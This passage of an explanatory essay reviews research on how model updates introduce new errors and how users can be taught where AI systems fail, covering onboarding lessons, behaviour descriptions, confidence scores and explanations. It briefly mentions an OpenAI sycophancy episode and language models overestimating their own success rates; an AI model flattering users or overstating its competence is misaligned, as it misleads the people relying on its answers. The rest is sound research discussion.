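Accuracy on the general comments is a weak measure of how well the models detect toxicity, because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, better than any of the prompts. Accuracy on that set mostly measures how often a model wrongly labels harmless comments as toxic.

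Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found similar instability in much newer models. Engineers use language models to grade how well a passage answers a search query. Yu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3 and kept two prompts fixed while changing the model. One prompt asked for a grade directly, and the other had the model answer a list of questions about the passage first. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, the share of grades matching human ones fell from about 58% to 37% with the direct prompt but rose from about 45% to 48% with the list of questions.

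With the direct prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the grades that the older model had got right. The paper reports a "regression rate" of 28.0% and describes it as over a quarter of the older model's correct grades, but the rate only makes sense as a share of all grades. If GPT-5 Mini had kept 72% of the correct ones, it would have been right at least 42% of the time, and it was right less often than that. With the list, the regression rate was 11.5%.

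Smaller updates did less harm. The rate was 2.3% with the direct prompt from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, Google models released within months of each other. Some of that may be chance, because Yu and colleagues confirmed that average scores stayed stable when they repeated a test but did not check whether individual grades did.

Old prompts can stop working on newer models because those models follow them more exactly. *Prompt Migration*, a 2025 paper on keeping an enterprise search product working, quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which warns that existing prompts "may not immediately work" because the model infers unstated rules less readily than earlier models. The paper treats rewriting prompts as a regular part of switching models. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), companies that build on commercial models have to switch about once a year.

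### Fewer new errors in language models

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that new errors were widespread when text classifiers were updated, and tried the remedies that Yan and colleagues had used for image models. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) introduced a method that takes a weighted average of the old and new models' internal numbers. When developers had only added training data, this cut new errors by up to a factor of three without losing the accuracy gained from the update.

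In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) work with general models that developers adapt to one task by training a small add-on. When the general model changes, they retrain the add-on, pulling it towards the new model where it predicts the next piece of text correctly and towards the old model where it doesn't.

On a multiple-choice language test, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 left accuracy at about 73% but introduced new errors on 10.3% of the questions. With the special training, accuracy was 79.5% and new errors fell to 6.1%, a 40% reduction. Much of the reduction came from making fewer mistakes overall. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests measuring new errors as a share of all the new model's errors, and that share fell only from 38% to 30%.

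The training method helped little when the new model was much better. When Microsoft's Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5 on the same test, accuracy rose by eight points, only 3.1% of the questions had new errors, and the method slightly increased that share. It is mainly useful for small, frequent updates, where users gain the least from relearning what the chatbot gets wrong.

Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that where a new model can't do better than the old one, it should make the same mistakes, because users may have found ways to cope with them. This is plausible for users who recognise the old mistakes, but the researchers tested only models, not people.

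Their approach requires answers that developers can mark as right or wrong, but chatbots answer open-ended requests. *FlipGuard* (2024), which tries to limit new errors while developers train a model on people's preferences, notes that the quality of such answers is hard to judge during training. OpenAI's 2025 description of its pre-launch checks lists test scores, expert trials, safety tests and small trials with users, but doesn't mention comparing the old and new versions answer by answer.

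### What OpenAI tells its users

Developers who pay for direct access to OpenAI's models have the most protection from these changes. In 2023 they could already choose a dated version of GPT-3.5 instead of the general name, which OpenAI periodically pointed at newer versions. A fixed version keeps its error boundary until OpenAI withdraws it, and then the developer faces all the changes at once. Four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested were due to disappear in 2024. GPT-4o stayed available to developers after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, and OpenAI promises developers advance notice of retirements.

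ChatGPT users get less notice. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice for o3, up from 15 for GPT-4o. It also lets organisations keep using some older models for a limited transition period (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). Extra time helps people move their work, but they still have to discover for themselves where the new model fails.

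Release notes could tell users what has changed. In 2023, Willison thought that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here". After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It did so in June 2025, warning that a new voice mode might sound slightly worse and occasionally produce gibberish or background music. Most later entries describe improvements, such as a more natural tone or better-paced answers. Between May 2025 and May 2026, no entry listed a type of question that a new text model answered worse than the one it replaced.

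For tasks with clear answers, it would be possible to list the kinds of errors an update introduces. Ma and colleagues found that toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of a set of GitHub discussions but 90% of the new errors. A moderator who knew this would recheck the comments that the new version labeled harmless. A company with its own test cases can find such patterns after each update, but an ordinary ChatGPT user can only go by the answers she happens to check.

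## Teaching users where the AI fails

The player in Marvin's factory repeatedly lost money before she worked out that Marvin failed on small circles. Somebody who knew the rule could have told her in one sentence. For a real AI system, somebody has to find the rule first, and people are not very good at putting such rules into words. In an earlier experiment by Hussein Mozannar and others, participants described the groups of cases where a simulated AI did much worse or much better than people. Only half described them correctly, and that half performed significantly better.

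In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the search for rules and built a short course around them.

### From data to lessons

Their method starts by recording how participants do the task alone, and in which cases they use the AI's answer when they can see it. The second record shows people's habits before any teaching, so the lessons can concentrate on cases where those habits are wrong.

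An algorithm then places all the cases in an embedding space, where similar images or texts lie close together. It searches for neighbourhoods where people would make fewer mistakes if they changed their habit of using or ignoring the AI. Each neighbourhood must contain neither too few cases nor too many. A set share of its cases must call for the same action, and switching to that action must bring a minimum gain.

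A neighbourhood on the map is defined by a centre and a radius, which would mean nothing to a user, so a language model describes it in words. The model receives captions of 15 cases from inside the neighbourhood and five from outside, and describes what sets the first group apart. The program then finds two counterexamples, the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds them to the examples, and has the model write a new description. For one group of road photographs, the first description mentioned highways at night but not that they were empty, because captions list the cars in a picture but never mention their absence. A counterexample showing a busy city street helped to correct this omission, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

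The user first reads a card with the average accuracy of the AI and of people, plus the AI's accuracy on a few types of case. She then gets one lesson per neighbourhood. In each lesson, she tries an example, with the option of using the AI's answer, and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then sees a description of the neighbourhood, advice to use or ignore the AI there, the accuracy of the AI and of people, and more examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

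### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the course on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw advice on screen, which told them whether to use the AI whenever a case fell into one of the groups. The table shows average accuracy:

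| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Advice on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (*p* = 0.042), with a margin of error from about 2 to 9 points. It is less clear that this gain came from learning about the AI. Another group practised with feedback on examples picked by a rival algorithm, without any descriptions, and reached 80.4% accuracy. Because this was not significantly better than no lessons, Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain their result. But accuracy after the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so practice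 may account for more than half of the gain.

The record of button presses raises the same doubt. After the lessons, people pressed "Use AI" on 25.5% of the images, up from 16.5%. If those nine extra uses per 100 images produced all 5.4 extra right answers, people would have been wrong on at least six in ten of those images without the AI, which is worse than chance. They may have chosen better moments to use the AI, or taken its answer into account without pressing the button. They may also have become better at spotting traffic lights, which a test without the AI after the lessons could have checked.

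The method is also weak at finding known groups. In a simulation, Mozannar and colleagues planted groups of cases on which the AI or the people did badly, then compared them with the groups the algorithm found. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for the road photographs and 0.17 for the exam questions. Three rival methods scored between 0.01 and 0.11.

On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. When people saw advice on screen without lessons, their accuracy was about 5 points lower, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.10), and they took six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues partly attribute the failure to the 20-point gap between GPT-3.5 and the participants. This fits the clerk's rule. If effort doesn't matter, a person who is right 53% of the time should override the AI only where it is right less often than that. GPT-3.5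 can be right more than 53% of the time even in some of its worst subjects.

### Seeing an error coming without being able to fix it

Stringham and colleagues re-examined unsuccessful attempts to reduce over-reliance by teaching people where language models go wrong. They grouped the cases in two datasets by labels that came with the data and found sizeable groups on which a model often failed, so there were failure patterns to teach. In their user study, teaching made people better at anticipating where the model was likely to err, but it did not raise the accuracy of people and AI together. The researchers think that teaching could work but needs better automatic methods of finding the failures.

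The two measures can diverge because a user's score with the AI depends on her own knowledge of the subject as much as on her understanding of the AI. If an AI gets 20 of 40 economics questions right, a user who has learned this might answer all 40 herself. If she is right 70% of the time, she gets 28 right, eight more than the AI. If she is right 40% of the time, she gets 16, four fewer than the AI, even though she has learned just as much about it.

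### A warning beside the case

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) showed users "behaviour descriptions" next to each case, so that they had nothing to memorise. These descriptions state how an AI performs on a type of case, for example that it is 20% accurate. Unlike an explanation of an AI's answer, a behaviour description reports a pattern without giving its cause. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping the descriptions short so that errors are easier to learn, covering only common or serious failures, and helping the user decide what to do.

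The researchers recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some with a simulated AI, and some with the same AI plus descriptions of its behavior. The researchers said the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases each person saw: 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. For reviews, the weak groups were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks.

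People who had both the AI and the descriptions beat people without any AI by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds. They did not significantly beat people who had the AI without descriptions, so the overall scores are weak evidence that the descriptions helped. On satellite images, people working alone were correct about 90% of the time, and neither the AI nor the descriptions improved on that.

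The description helped most clearly on pictures of two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. On these pictures, people who had the AI but no description did worse than people working without the AI, and the description removed that harm. On reviews, the gain over working without the AI came from the ordinary cases, where the AI was good. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an AI in general once they know which errors to expect, but people who had the AI without descriptions also improved on the ordinary cases.

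Participants judging reviews left useful information unused. A review is either real or fake, so reversing the answers of an AI that is 20% accurate on one type of review gives 80% accuracy. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed all the others would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. Participants with descriptions scored below the 73% the AI achieved alone. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Telling them "Usually wrong here, so choose the opposite" might have worked better than giving an accuracy figure.

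### Knowing how it works and knowing when it errs

Many introductions to AI explain how a system works but not where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested how this omission affects people's ability to catch mistakes. The researchers, from McGill University, Microsoft Research and the University of Michigan, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever a participant pressed a key, an assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text.

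Beforehand, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it works, for instance that a language model writes the suggestions and the program filters them before showing them. The program then put one grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions.

| | Video on use only | Video on use and workings |
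|---|---|---|
| Knew that the program filters suggestions | 21% | 79% |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Rating for ease of use, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The second group understood the system better, but its finished letters had more errors per word, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Both groups avoided many flawed suggestions, since choosing at random would have introduced a mistake 40% of the time. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

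The result needs replication. Sixteen of the 24 people in the first group were native English speakers, compared with ten in the second. When the researchers accounted for this, the difference in flawed suggestions accepted was no longer significant (*p* = 0.07). They report no such check for errors in the finished letters. A pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with 22% of accepted suggestions flawed in the group that learned only how to use the assistant and 11% in the other.

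Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much, or that people sensibly preferred speed to polish. The word "filters" may also have misled people. The program removed duplicates and blocked content, but a viewer could easily assume that it removed mistakes too.

Nothing in the longer video could have helped people predict the mistakes, because the program chose the flawed suggestions at random. The study therefore shows how an explanation can affect people's attention, but not whether knowing how a system works helps when its errors have a pattern. That probably depends on the system. Rismani and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it. A driver who knows that it reacts to the distance from the car ahead can work out that it may not stop at a red light. Knowing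 how a language model works doesn't help a writer predict its errors in this way. The prompting overview associated with worse answers among the consultants also didn't cover where the AI fails.

### Confidence scores

A user who can't learn the error boundary might still manage if each answer came with a sign of how far to trust it. A confidence score can do this only if it is calibrated and differs between cases. If the AI that reads the clerk's receipts displays "80%" on all 100 of them, the figure is accurate, but she still earns nothing. If it instead displays 95% on 60 receipts and 57.5% on the other 40, again accurately, she can accept the 60, override the rest and earn $1.80 on average, without knowing what the 40 have in common. Knowing exactly where the errors are would earn her $3.20. If the AI displays 95% where it is right only 75% of the time, she loses a cent on average each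 time she accepts such an answer.

Studies conflict on whether real users benefit. Parakh, Bowers and Feigh, in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, cite experiments from 2020 in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust, and others in which uncertainty information had mixed or inconclusive effects. Part of their explanation is that a low confidence score should make a user rely less on that answer but may make her trust the AI more overall, because she sees that it gives warnings. A study that measures only overall trust would miss the first effect.

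A proposed experiment would give players of a naval strategy game advice from two AI agents, with or without confidence scores. The researchers would count how often players accept confident advice and reject unconfident advice. This count measures whether players act on the score, and it is a good measure of reliance only if the score is accurate.

The traffic-light experiment offers weaker support for confidence scores. All participants with the AI saw its confidence and a box around the supposed traffic light, but those who got no lessons did no better than people working without the AI. No group saw the AI's answers without scores, so the scores may have helped a little, but they weren't enough on their own to make the AI useful.

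A language model can also express doubt in words. In the exam experiment, GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and in some of these it wrote that the question couldn't be answered from the information given. Mozannar and colleagues believe that people already learned from such remarks when to think harder, which would leave less for the lessons to add. This is a guess, because they didn't compare what people did with and without a remark. Even users who heed every warning could still miss errors that come without one, and in the programming tests from 2025 all the language models overestimated their success rates.

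### Explanations

An explanation helps only if it makes right answers look better than wrong ones, or lets the user check an answer faster than she could work it out. Accepting more answers does not help by itself. Suppose explanations lead the clerk to accept 90% of the right readings instead of 70%, and 70% of the wrong ones instead of 50%. She still earns 64 cents per 100 receipts, because the extra errors cost as much as the extra right readings bring in. If the penalty for errors were higher, she would earn less with explanations than without them.

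Cabrera and colleagues review research in which explanations increased people's reliance on an AI whether it was right or wrong, and some human-AI teams did worse than the person or the AI alone. In one experiment, people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at noticing its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in. One remedy, which Parakh and colleagues attribute to a 2021 study by Bansal and others, is to show explanations only when the AI has high confidence. If that confidence is accurate, the explanations persuade people mainly when they should agree.

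An explanation can also affect how a user judges later cases. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite work in which explanations changed people's mental models and incorrect explanations distorted them. They point out that most research treats the decision-maker as fixed and measures only how well she decides with the AI's help. In such a study, an explanation that helped her with one case but misled her about the next would look like a success.

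### How long the lessons last

Mozannar and colleagues tested people immediately after the lessons, and participants in Cabrera and colleagues' study could see the descriptions as they worked. Neither experiment shows what users remember a month later, or whether they still watch for the groups where the AI is weak after it has given a long run of right answers.

There is some evidence that people keep what they learn from working with an AI. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices who had AI input only while training to diagnose cancer later made more accurate diagnoses without it than novices who had trained alone, and were better at judging how confident to be in their diagnoses. However, they could have learned to diagnose cancer without learning which cases the AI gets wrong.

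*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes how to test whether checking factual claims with an AI has lasting effects on people. After practising with the AI, participants judge new claims without it, and the researcher compares them with people who practised another way. Researchers could use the same design, with one change, to test knowledge of an AI's errors. Participants would come back after several weeks, see new cases without any descriptions or advice, and predict which ones the AI will get wrong.

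Rules of this kind probably don't transfer to other tasks. A driver who has learned whether to trust a particular traffic-light detector on empty highways at night hasn't learned from that how well a chatbot handles tax questions. She might develop a more general habit, such as asking how an AI performs on the type of case in front of her, but the two teaching experiments didn't test for this.

An update can make the rules users were taught wrong, just as it can with rules they found themselves. Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each new version, though they didn't test this. A calibrated confidence score has an advantage because users can keep the same threshold after an update, as long as the developers recalibrate the score.

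Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm might make relearning after an update easier, because it looks for groups of cases where people's existing habits lead to mistakes. Developers could enter the old rules as the users' habit, run the new version on the same cases and reuse the record of how people perform without the AI. The algorithm would then pick out mainly the groups where the old advice now causes errors. The researchers didn't try this, but the doctor whose new classifier errs on elderly patients might need only one new lesson.
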